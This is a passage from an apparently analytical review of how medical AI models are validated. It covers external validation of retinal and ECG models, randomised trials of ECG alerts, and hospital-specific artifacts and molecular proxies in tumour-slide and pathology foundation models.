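Label errors can also substantially lower a model's measured AUROC. Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.90. At a new hospital, one in ten people recorded as ill is actually healthy, and one in ten recorded as healthy is actually ill, regardless of how their photographs look. If we pick one person from each group, both records are right in 81% of pairs, and the model ranks 90% of those pairs correctly. In 18% of pairs, one record is wrong, so both people are ill or both are healthy, and the model's ranking matches the records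 half the time. In the remaining 1%, both records are wrong, and the ranking matches them only 10% of the time. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.729 + 0.090 + 0.001 = 0.82, although the model is as good as before.

The sex model's results at Moorfields show how to check for a shifted cut-off. Accuracy fell for both sexes, from 88.8% to 83.9% for women and from 83.6% to 72.2% for men. If the scores had only shifted towards "female", accuracy would have fallen for men but risen for women, so the model must also have become worse at telling the sexes apart. A shift could still explain why accuracy fell more for men.

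The camera's effect on a model's predictions is easiest to check when the same people have been photographed with several cameras. *Deep Learning–Derived Retinal Age Detects Cognitive Impairment* used a US collection of 5,737 photographs from 1,067 people, taken with three types of camera. If a model estimates very different ages from photographs of the same eye taken with two cameras in the same week, the difference must come from the cameras.

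There is no single figure for how often retinal models perform worse elsewhere. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 systematic review of programs that detect macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, found no clear difference in performance between studies with and without external validation. The nine studies with it had an average sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.94, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 in the five without it. But these studies tested different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one model's performance fell when it was used at a new hospital. Reviews that examine that change, such as the one on sudden kidney failure, have been less encouraging. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* also reports that accuracy in autism research often falls in external validation.

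Macular degeneration is also an easier case than most discoveries, because eye doctors can see it in the photographs and check the labels. Yet even for eye disease, a review of 270 studies found a severe lack of real-world clinical validation, according to *Ophthalmic AI Fails the Clinical Trial Test* (Yesil, 2026).

A score that stays high in a new population can also mislead. Suppose a second hospital recruited children with autism this year, photographed them with its newest camera, and took its comparison group from old files. If the Seoul model relies on signs of a newer camera, it could score close to 1.00 there too. Likewise, the high score for ADHD adds little support for the autism result, because the researchers assembled both datasets in much the same way.

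## Following patients forward with electrocardiogram predictors

External validation can miss an artifact shared by the training and external data, so researchers also test models by scoring patients and waiting to see who falls ill. Nobody knows the outcome when the model produces its score, so the outcome can't leak into the inputs.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard recording takes ten seconds, and doctors use it mainly to look for abnormal rhythms and damaged muscle. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that the heart pumps out with each beat. A value well below 50% means the heart is pumping weakly. Doctors usually measure the ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that is too expensive for screening everyone.

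### Detecting a weak heart from an ECG

In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise ejection fractions of 35% or less from ECGs. They used the ECGs of 44,959 patients at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and took the labels from the patients' echocardiograms. On 52,870 other Mayo patients, the network's AUROC was 0.93. It flagged 86.3% of the patients with ejection fractions that low and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others.

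Models of this kind have mostly remained accurate at new sites. Carter, Johnson and Strom (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, report an AUROC of 0.92 for 13,960 patients at four US sites. Only 30.5% of the people the algorithm flagged had a low ejection fraction, largely because only 7.9% of the patients had one. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, note that the algorithm's sensitivity falls from 84.5% to 76.5% if the ECGs it couldn't process are counted as errors. They also cite a test in Leipzig, where an existing model had an AUROC of 0.878 overall and 0.815 in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

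Outsiders can check only a few of these models. Bollmann and colleagues describe a comparison whose organisers found 51 published models but could test only four. Those four had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.93, but the models that developers share may perform better than the ones they don't.

Some results were weaker. *Prediction of Systolic Heart Failure from Real-World ECG Data* describes a model whose training labels came from diagnosis codes in patients' records instead of echocardiograms. Its AUROC was 0.962 in internal validation but 0.797 on outside patients whose labels came from echocardiograms. Both the patients and the source of the labels changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, two models had AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.925 but caught only 46% and 64% of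 the women with a low ejection fraction. They still ranked the women well, so a lower cut-off would have caught more cases, but with more false alarms. The models may have missed cases because they rely partly on signs of age, which would lower the scores of women young enough to be pregnant.

The external results make it unlikely that the models mainly recognise Mayo's equipment, but they don't rule out proxies such as age or an old heart attack.

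### False alarms that later come true

In Attia and colleagues' test, the network flagged some people who did not have a weak heart. These flags count as errors on a held-out test, but the people flagged later developed a weak heart at 4.1 times the rate of those the network had cleared (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, told Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2019) that the network had presumably found "very early, subtle EKG changes" that come before the heart muscle weakens.

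Such errors can be better evidence than correct answers. If the network had flagged these people because of noise, they would have developed weak hearts no more often than anyone else. The network must have responded to something associated with future illness, though it may not be an early electrical sign of that illness.

The cut-off may be part of the explanation. According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, 59% of the network's false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%. Their hearts were already somewhat weak, and because echocardiogram readings vary, a person measured at 37% one year could measure 34% the next without any real change. But Bollmann and colleagues say the people in the follow-up had a normal first scan. The Leipzig team also tried to predict future weakness in people with an ejection fraction of at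 least 50%, with what *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* calls moderate success, so borderline readings are unlikely to explain everything.

Closer monitoring could also produce the result, because doctors find a weak heart only in people they scan again. Suppose 2% of flagged patients and 2% of cleared patients develop one within five years. If doctors rescan 80% of the flagged patients and 20% of the cleared ones, they will find it in 1.6% of the flagged group and 0.4% of the cleared group. The flagged patients then appear to have four times the risk, although the true risk is the same. This could happen even if doctors never see the score, since a patient with chest pain or a visibly abnormal ECG is more likely to get another scan.

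Shared risk factors are harder to rule out. High blood pressure, for example, alters the ECG and can eventually weaken the heart, so it could produce this link, as it could produce the one between retinal age and stroke.

A study by Akshay Desai and colleagues, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *JACC Featured Science* (2025), addresses both problems. It covered 14,126 people from long-running community studies, which generally examine participants on a schedule that doesn't depend on their symptoms. People with a positive ECG score were 10 to 20 times as likely to develop heart failure as those with a negative one. The researchers acknowledge that ECG scores contain information about age and sex, so they compared the scores with PREVENT-HF, a calculator that estimates heart failure risk from ordinary measurements.

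Adding the ECG scores gave a net reclassification improvement of 0.086 to 0.125 when the calculator's cut-off was a 10% risk. This measure adds the improvement among people who later fall ill to the improvement among those who don't. For example, correctly flagging another 12% of future patients while wrongly flagging another 2% of the others would give 0.10. With a cut-off of 20%, the gain was 0.327 to 0.403, but the calculator alone then flagged only 5.8% of participants, so part of that gain may come from flagging more people. The ECG therefore seems to add information to the usual risk factors. That information could reflect early heart damage, as the researchers suggest, or a risk factor that the calculator leaves out.

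*An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Early Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* reports an even larger difference. Among patients whose ECGs had been read as normal one to two years before an echocardiogram, those the model flagged had 9.89 times the risk of a low ejection fraction. Everyone in the study eventually had a scan, which reduces the problem of unequal monitoring. But unless they also had a normal scan at the time of the ECG, some may already have had a weak heart. The group was also unusual, since about a quarter turned out to have an ejection fraction of 50% or less.

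### Trials of acting on the score

Follow-up can show that a score predicts illness, but not that patients benefit when doctors see the score. To test whether patients benefit, researchers have to choose at random which doctors or patients get the score.

The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), randomly assigned 120 primary-care teams at 45 US clinics and hospitals to see the ECG score or work as usual. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomly assigned individual patients on the wards of a hospital in Taiwan. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, also worked in Taiwan, but their model predicted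 death instead of a weak heart. Their software warned the doctor when a patient's score was high.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With the score | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 22,641 | New diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 13,631 | The same diagnosis within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 13,631 | Death within 30 days | 4.3% | 4.5% |
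| Lin and colleagues | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |

In EAGLE, showing doctors the model's score led to about one extra diagnosis of low ejection fraction per 200 patients. The model flagged 6% of patients, and doctors who saw the score sent 49.6% of these for an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% in the usual-care group. They diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% of all flagged patients, compared with 14.5% under usual care. If every diagnosis came from a scan, 38% to 39% of the scans of flagged patients found a low ejection fraction in both groups, so the extra scans found it about as often as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway.

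Doctors in the usual-care group never saw the score, so their scans also provide a rough measure of unequal monitoring. They scanned 38.1% of the flagged patients and only about 17% of the others, assuming the model flagged 6% of this group too. Flagged patients were therefore more than twice as likely to get a scan but about 19 times as likely to get a diagnosis (14.5% against roughly 0.8%), so unequal scanning can explain only a small part of the difference in diagnoses. These diagnoses came within 90 days, so most of the patients probably already had weak hearts. If scanning were equally uneven over several years, it could account for about half of the fourfold risk in Attia and colleagues' follow-up.

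In Tsai and colleagues' trial, doctors made more diagnoses without ordering more scans. Among the flagged patients whom doctors scanned, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction in the group with alerts, compared with 20.2% in the group without. More of the flagged patients in the alert group saw a cardiologist, which may have helped doctors choose whom to scan, but the researchers examined this only after seeing the results. They had originally registered a trial of 84,000 patients, with an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days as the outcome. They updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients entered the trial. They disclosed and explained the changes, but a late change of outcome makes a positive result less convincing.

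Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials of diagnosis with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. The score raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this result as high in its text but as low in its table, partly because doctors knew which patients had scores. Doctors have to see a score to act on it, so this is hardly a flaw. Better reasons for caution are that the trials used different follow-up periods and that the Nigerian one combined the ECG with a digital stethoscope.

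None of these three trials showed that earlier diagnosis prevents deaths or hospital stays. In Tsai and colleagues' trial, the alerts led to only about 27 extra diagnoses among 6,840 patients, too few for treatment to have much effect on the 30-day death rate. Two other trials of ECG screening had not reported results by September 2026.

Lin and colleagues found about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates, ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The benefit appeared mainly in patients with high scores, who also received more intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

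### A useful score can still rest on a proxy

Lin and colleagues' trial tested whether patients do better when doctors receive the warning. It could not show which feature of the ECG produces the score, because the researchers randomised the warnings, not the features. A trial of a rule that flags everyone over 80 might show fewer deaths without anyone discovering anything in the ECG, if doctors checked the flagged patients more often and caught some infections early.

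Their score probably partly reflects general illness. Of the patient characteristics the researchers examined, it was most closely related to age, heart rate and an early-warning score that clinicians use to spot patients who are getting worse. Among patients in the usual-care group, a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, even after adjustment for age and sex. This is evidence against reading the score as a sign of heart disease alone, but it is not a fault in the model, which the team trained to predict death from any cause.

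In patients with high scores, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. The estimate rests on few deaths, and its confidence interval runs from a 44% to a 99% reduction. The fall may reflect a specific effect on the heart, but doctors who pay more attention to very ill patients could also prevent cardiac deaths even if the ECG showed nothing new about the heart.

Researchers could test whether the ECG adds anything to these simple signs by randomising patients to warnings from either the model or a rule based on age, heart rate and the early-warning score. If both saved the same number of lives, a hospital could use either, and the trial would not support a claim that the ECG contains a new sign. Such claims, including the one about sudden cardiac death, need separate evidence about the feature itself.

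A trial can also fail even when the model predicts well. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial of a machine-learning screen for atrial fibrillation. Doctors diagnosed it or a related rhythm disorder in 5.63% of high-risk people who were offered testing and 4.93% of those who were not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the people who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. This suggests that low uptake weakened the result, but these people chose to be tested and may differ from those who declined, so the comparison is no longer randomised.

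### Sex and mortality

Siegersma, van de Leur and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural networks reveal novel sex-specific electrocardiographic features relevant for mortality risk*, trained a network to tell men from women using normal ECGs from a hospital in Utrecht. The AUROC was 0.96 on other patients at the hospital, 0.89 on people from two Russian cities and 0.94 on residents of a new district of Utrecht.

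Predicting sex from an ECG is less surprising than predicting it from the retina, because doctors have long known that men's and women's ECGs differ on average in heart rate and in the timing and height of the waves. Barthels, Gruwez and colleagues, in *Prediction of Sex From a 12-lead ECG Using Deep Learning*, found an AUROC of 0.959 in 150,052 patients. Their heat maps highlighted the P wave, which the heart's upper chambers produce. In atrial fibrillation, which disrupts the P wave, the AUROC fell to 0.860. It was 0.934 in people over 60, so the older age of patients with atrial fibrillation probably explains only part of the drop. Some of the signal could still be an artifact that hospitals share, since staff may place the chest electrodes differently on women. But the known sex differences make a largely biological explanation likely.

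The link with mortality is more doubtful. Siegersma and colleagues' network misclassified the sex of 11% of the hospital patients, who had about 1.4 times the mortality of correctly classified patients of the same sex, after accounting for age. The researchers had expected misclassified patients to live about as long as people of the sex the network assigned them. Because women live longer on average, they therefore expected men classified as women to outlive other men, but these men died sooner.

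Illness could explain this. Women's hearts beat faster on average, so a fast heartbeat makes a man's ECG look more like a woman's, and fever, pain or poor fitness can all raise the heart rate. The misclassified men had a median heart rate of 74 beats per minute, against 67 for the other men. Adjusting for heart rate shrank the link between misclassification and death in men by 41%, which corresponds to a fall in the hazard ratio from 1.38 to about 1.21. In women, heart rate explained only 12% of the link and no other single ECG measurement explained more than 18%, so most of the link remains unexplained. The researchers excluded people with less than a year of follow-up, which removed many patients who were already dying but not those with slower illnesses.

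The finding was weaker among residents of the new district, who were followed for a median of 16.9 years. Misclassified men had 0.39 times the mortality of other men, and misclassified women had 1.61 times that of other women. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only two misclassified men and 11 misclassified women died, so the results are compatible with both the original 1.4 and no link.

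The heart rates are more informative than these few deaths. Among the residents, misclassified and correctly classified men had the same median heart rate of 60, and in the Russian group the medians were 62 and 63. Misclassified men had unusually fast heartbeats only in the hospital, which supports the idea that illness is a large part of the explanation there.

The residents were a flawed test, however, because the network's cut-off worked differently for them. It misclassified 29% of the women and 6% of the men, compared with 4% of women and 16% of men in the hospital follow-up, so being misclassified did not mean the same thing for residents as for hospital patients. A better test would reset the cut-off for the new population, follow enough people to record hundreds of deaths, and compare people of the same age and resting heart rate.

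## Testing tumour-slide models across hospitals and patient subgroups

Stratified testing, such as comparing people of the same age and heart rate, checks whether a model still works among patients who match on a suspected proxy or artifact. Researchers who study tumour slides combine it with hospital-held-out validation, which keeps all slides from certain hospitals out of training. Hospital-held-out validation can show whether a model relies on artifacts that hospitals leave on their slides, while stratified testing can show whether it relies on proxies within the tumour itself.

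### Reading genes from a stained slide

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at a thin slice of the tumour under a microscope. A laboratory freezes the tissue, or preserves it in formalin and embeds it in wax, and then cuts the slice. It stains the slice with haematoxylin, which turns the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes a digital image so large that models usually process it as thousands of small square tiles.

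Pathologists can see a cancer's type and its grade, a rating of how abnormal the tumour looks, on a slide, but finding a mutated gene requires a separate molecular test. A mutation can change how cells grow and arrange themselves, though, and a model trained on slides from patients with known test results might learn to recognise the change. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review, covers 110 studies of this idea in cancers of the digestive system and liver alone. Other models predict survival, and one turned out to draw on tumour cells lying next to fat.

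Many of these studies use cross-validation. *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers*, for example, used threefold cross-validation to test predictions of mutations, protein levels and patients' survival. This method divides the patients into three groups and uses each group to test a model trained on the other two. If researchers assign patients to the groups at random, most hospitals will have slides in both the training and test sets, as with any random split.

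### Keeping whole hospitals out of training

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, measured how much this matters in The Cancer Genome Atlas, the US collection that also supplied the data on microbes in tumours. They trained networks to identify which hospital or tissue bank had submitted a slide. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers. A network given only clinical details, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain little of the result.

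The site signature can arise at almost every step of preparing and scanning a slide. Freezing and formalin distort tissue in different ways, laboratories use different dye recipes and staining times, and scanners differ in calibration and file compression. Researchers usually try to remove the signature with stain normalisation, which shifts the colours of every image towards a common reference. After normalisation, networks still identified the hospital with an average AUROC above 0.850 in every cancer.

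Normalisation mainly changes the overall colours, but slides from different hospitals also differ in texture (how each pixel's brightness relates to its neighbours'). In normalised breast cancer slides, the hospitals differed more in every measure of texture than in any measure of colour. Evening out the texture as well might hide which hospital a slide came from, but a model needs texture to recognise a tumour.

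Howard and colleagues also altered the staining in slides from 23 of 69 patients at a single hospital, then trained a network to pick out those 23. Its AUROC was 1.00, and converting the images to greyscale lowered it only to 0.934. A difference in staining can therefore produce scores like those for identifying hospitals, even after a correction removes all colour.

Hospitals also differ in their patients. Tumour stage, for example, varied between hospitals in all six cancers, so a model could predict it partly from the site signature, as in the example of hospitals A and B. To find out how often this happened, the researchers predicted 58 features of patients and tumours with two kinds of threefold cross-validation. One mixed slides from different hospitals, and the other kept all of a hospital's slides in the same group. Because a random assignment of hospitals could put most patients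 with a rare mutation in one group, a program searched for the assignment that kept the groups as similar as possible.

| What the model predicted | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
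| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The average fall was 0.069. Of the 56 features that models could predict when the hospitals were mixed, 51 had lower scores when the hospitals were kept apart, and 20 were no longer detectable. Scores fell little or not at all for features that pathologists can see, such as grade and most tumour types, and for several mutations, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer.

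Predictions of ancestry show how the shortcut works. Of the sites that supplied breast cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. Models trained on Chicago slides misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry more often than models trained without those slides. Only three of the 20 Chicago patients in this test had European ancestry, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

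A feature that disappears in this test may still be real. Some of the mutations are rare, so a few patients can change the score a lot, which may be why several AUROCs fell below 0.5. Keeping hospitals apart can also hide a real association that exists at only one of them. A feature that passes the test still needs external validation, because the whole collection may share an artifact. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which up to 32% of the genetic changes that models could predict in the Atlas's breast cancers were undetectable in outside cohorts.

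### Foundation models still recognise the hospital

Many teams now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In pathology, it learns from up to several million unlabelled slides to turn each tile into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A small classifier then learns to predict the diagnosis from these numbers. Training on such varied slides could in principle teach the model to ignore which hospital a slide came from.

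In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained tumour classifiers on lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. In every test set, the normal tiles came from one hospital and the tumour tiles from the other. When each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles for training, accuracy was above 90%. When the hospitals were swapped between training and testing, so that the one supplying normal tiles for training supplied tumour tiles for testing and vice versa, accuracy fell to 50% or less, and below 20% for some models. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour. Stain normalisation improved accuracy but left it below 50%.

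Real datasets are rarely this lopsided, but accuracy already dropped clearly when tumours made up 83% of one hospital's training tiles and 17% of the other's. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) traced such errors to individual tiles. They classified each tile by the tiles most similar to it, then checked which of those had led to wrong answers. With the Phikon-v2 model, more than 95% of the closest misleading tiles came from the same hospital as the misclassified tile, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

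PathoROB, a benchmark published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, makes this comparison for 20 foundation models. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and other partners, says it contains about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as normal tissue and various cancers. *HERO* (2026) explains that in the datasets used for the public ranking, every centre contributes equally to each class, so knowing the hospital doesn't help to guess the tissue.

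The benchmark's robustness index measures whether a model places tiles close together because they show the same tissue or because they come from the same hospital. For each tile, a program finds the k most similar tiles from other slides, called its nearest neighbours. It counts those with the same tissue but another hospital (SO) and those with other tissue but the same hospital (OS). Neighbours that match in both respects, or in neither, do not count, because they can't separate the two influences. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula, which adds the counts over all tiles:

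R = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS)

Suppose a tumour tile from Utrecht has 11 nearest neighbours: seven tumour tiles from Utrecht, three tumour tiles from Nijmegen and one normal tile from Utrecht. The seven match the tile in both tissue and hospital, so they are not counted, and this tile alone would give 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The index is 1 when all the counted neighbours match in tissue only, and 0 when they all match in hospital only.

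Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 in an earlier version of the study. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the numbers the models produced with 88% to 98% accuracy. BIFOLD describes one clearly malignant tile that a model confidently labelled normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models trained on both images and text. But Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve foundation models on altered images and found that medium-sized ones performed at least as well as larger ones, so size alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

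A model can have this weakness and still score well on ordinary accuracy. In Grisi and colleagues' tests on lymph-node tiles, the models CONCH and Hibou-L both separated tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy, but CONCH had a robustness index of 0.66 and Hibou-L had 0.01. A network trained on everyday photographs had an index of 0.56, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was less accurate at finding tumours (91.9%), so a high index alone doesn't make a model useful.

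Grisi and colleagues also found a flaw in the index. It ignores neighbours that match a tile in both tissue and hospital. Most neighbours of the lymph-node tiles did, so only 10% to 46% of the tiles, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted. Their alternative scores every tile by comparing its average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue from other hospitals with its average distance to the five nearest tiles of other tissue from the same hospital. The models' ranking barely changed (correlation 0.95), but the new scores showed that the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 9.2% of tiles in the best model and 99.3% in the worst.

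PathoROB's developers tried to repair the models without retraining them by combining stain normalisation with batch correction, which adjusts a model's numbers to reduce differences between hospitals. This made hospital-driven errors less likely but did not eliminate them. Retraining works better, at least on the index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the average for ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's score from 0.47 to 0.81. None of the five hospitals that supplied the lymph-node slides took part in the retraining, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar hospitals.

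However, a better robustness score doesn't guarantee fewer errors at such hospitals. Grisi and colleagues found that their own score's correlation with how well a model withstood a planted link between hospital and diagnosis was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals used in training, but 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. Both scores also require a record of where each tile came from, so neither can detect an unrecorded artifact.

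Individual slides can carry signatures too. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine prostate slides from nine patients at one centre. Seven foundation models identified the tissue's growth pattern with 72% to 80% accuracy when the training and test tiles came from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% when the training tiles came from the other eight slides. Nine slides are very few, and part of the gap may reflect real differences between the patients' tumours. The model that recognised individual slides most easily was also the most accurate on new ones, so a model can contain a slide's signature without its classifier depending on that signature.

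### A proxy inside the tumour

Even if every hospital used the same dyes and scanner, a model could predict BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer from microsatellite instability (MSI), which often accompanies them. MSI is a failure of DNA repair that leaves errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, and it changes how the tumour looks.

The following invented figures for 1,000 colorectal tumours show how well this would work.

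| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 100 | 100 |
| Without MSI | 40 | 760 |

Suppose a model recognises MSI perfectly but has learned nothing else about BRAF. If we pick one tumour with the mutation and one without, there is a 63% chance that only the mutated one has MSI (100/140 × 760/860), and the model then ranks the pair correctly. In another 34% of pairs, both tumours have MSI or neither does, so they tie. The AUROC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. However, if we test only tumours with MSI, or only tumours without it, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.50.

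Such a model would probably pass external validation, because BRAF mutations and MSI occur together at most hospitals. It would fail at a clinic for families with Lynch syndrome, an inherited cause of MSI in which BRAF mutations are rare. It could also mislead doctors about treatment. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* explains that MSI predicts a response to certain immune therapies, while the most common BRAF mutation is treated with drugs that block the BRAF protein. In the invented example, the model would flag 100 patients who don't have the mutation and miss 40 who do.

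Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, looked for such proxies in breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. They used data from 8,221 patients, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). They identified which molecular markers tended to occur together or separately, then tested models within groups of patients who had the same value of a related marker. Models for BRAF did much worse among patients with the same MSI status, and models for MSI did worse among patients with the same BRAF status. Predictions of BRAF had held up when Howard and colleagues kept hospitals apart in their test, but that kind of test can't detect a proxy that exists at every hospital.

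Grade is another likely proxy, because some mutations are more common in tumours that look very abnormal. The simplest check is to predict the marker from the pathologist's grade alone. For certain markers, the models scored just over 80% and grade alone about 75%, according to the University of Warwick, where Dawood led the study. Most of the molecular information those models appeared to provide was therefore already available from the pathologist's grade.

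Dawood and colleagues also trained separate models for breast tumours of each grade. The AUROC for TP53 mutations was 0.84 with all grades together and about 0.73 within grades. Some of this drop could come from training on fewer patients. But 0.73 is well above chance, so the slides seem to contain some information about TP53 beyond the grade.

The endometrial cancer models were trained on the Atlas and tested on another US collection, in which TP53 mutations and tumour grade had a different relationship. The models used numbers from TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports.

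| AUROC for TP53 mutations | Atlas, all tumours | Atlas, high grade only | Outside, all tumours | Outside, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for one marker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Model for several markers at once | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

An older type of model had an AUROC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the Atlas but only 0.36, worse than guessing, on those in the outside collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to TP53 mutations being less common in the outside collection's high-grade tumours. That can't fully explain it, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common a mutation is, and all the tumours in this comparison were high grade. The model may have relied on finer differences in appearance or on other mutations whose link to TP53 was different in the new patients. Chance may also have contributed if the subgroup was small.

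A model can score lower among tumours of the same grade even if it has learned real biology. If a TP53 mutation makes a tumour more aggressive, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, so comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the real signal. Testing within each grade therefore shows what a model adds to the pathologist's judgment, which is more useful for a hospital to know, but it can understate how much the mutation changes the tissue.

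An overall score can hide a model's errors on a small subgroup. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes a model that classified most image patches from mucinous breast tumours as lacking hormone receptors, although most such tumours have them. The paper suggests that the model was trained on too few examples of these tumours. The error would hardly affect the overall AUROC because mucinous tumours are uncommon, but doctors who relied on the model could withhold hormone treatment from patients who need it.

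### What the reviewers disputed

One reviewer asked whether the problem came from the models Dawood and colleagues had chosen, since other groups had reported reliable results when they predicted many markers together. In response, the team added the TITAN models, whose scores also fell within subgroups, even when one model predicted several markers at once and could have learned how the markers relate. This is good evidence that the choice of model isn't the main cause, although it doesn't show that every published model has the problem.

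Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations were the cause. The team replied that, in the breast cancer data, patients with and without each marker were similar in age and sex, with at most a moderate difference in race for one marker. They also repeated the analysis in 717 White patients. Among these patients, the AUROC for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that guides hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall but 0.66 for grade 1 tumours. Race therefore can't explain that drop, though other differences between patients could still contribute.

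The same reviewer wanted a model that corrected for the links between markers, and asked whether there were too few patients with each combination. Dawood and colleagues said they aimed to diagnose the problem. They doubted that more data would be enough, because a training set would need nearly every plausible combination of mutations. For BRAF, that would mean many tumours with the mutation but not MSI, and many with MSI but not the mutation.

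The reviewers also questioned the practical value of these models. One noted that a standard test for the oestrogen receptor is readily available and asked, "Why accept 90% when 100% is easily attainable?" The researchers agreed that their models should not replace molecular tests. They proposed using the models to decide whom to test first, or to study old samples with too little tissue left for other tests. They declined to name a minimum AUROC because the accuracy a hospital needs depends on what it does with the result and how serious an error would be.

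The published correspondence is only partly reassuring about these replies. The editors had waited for a second report on the revised paper but went ahead with only one, from the reviewer who had called the original "excellent". The two reviewers who had raised most of these objections did not assess the replies in that round.

### Predictions that held up in new patients

MSI has some of the strongest support. A model trained to predict many colorectal markers at once reached an average AUROC of 0.93 for MSI in its main external validation, compared with 0.78 for BRAF. The study used 1,376 patients from five cohorts, with another 536 from two public datasets for validation. MSI was also among the features that models could still predict when Howard and colleagues trained and tested them on separate hospitals, and it is well known to affect how tumours look. The drop in performance within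 BRAF subgroups means that a model may also use other features, but it doesn't cancel this evidence.

The same colorectal model had an external score of 0.86 for mutations in RNF43, for which the score had fallen to 0.494 in Howard and colleagues' test. Larger datasets and better models may explain the difference, but RNF43 mutations are also common in tumours with MSI. The model could therefore be largely recognising MSI, and it would have to be tested separately in tumours with and without MSI to find out.

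*Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* points out that some studies define MSI by missing repair proteins and others by changes in the DNA. These tests sometimes disagree, so even a good model will not match laboratory results perfectly, and its score may be lower at another hospital because that hospital defines MSI differently.

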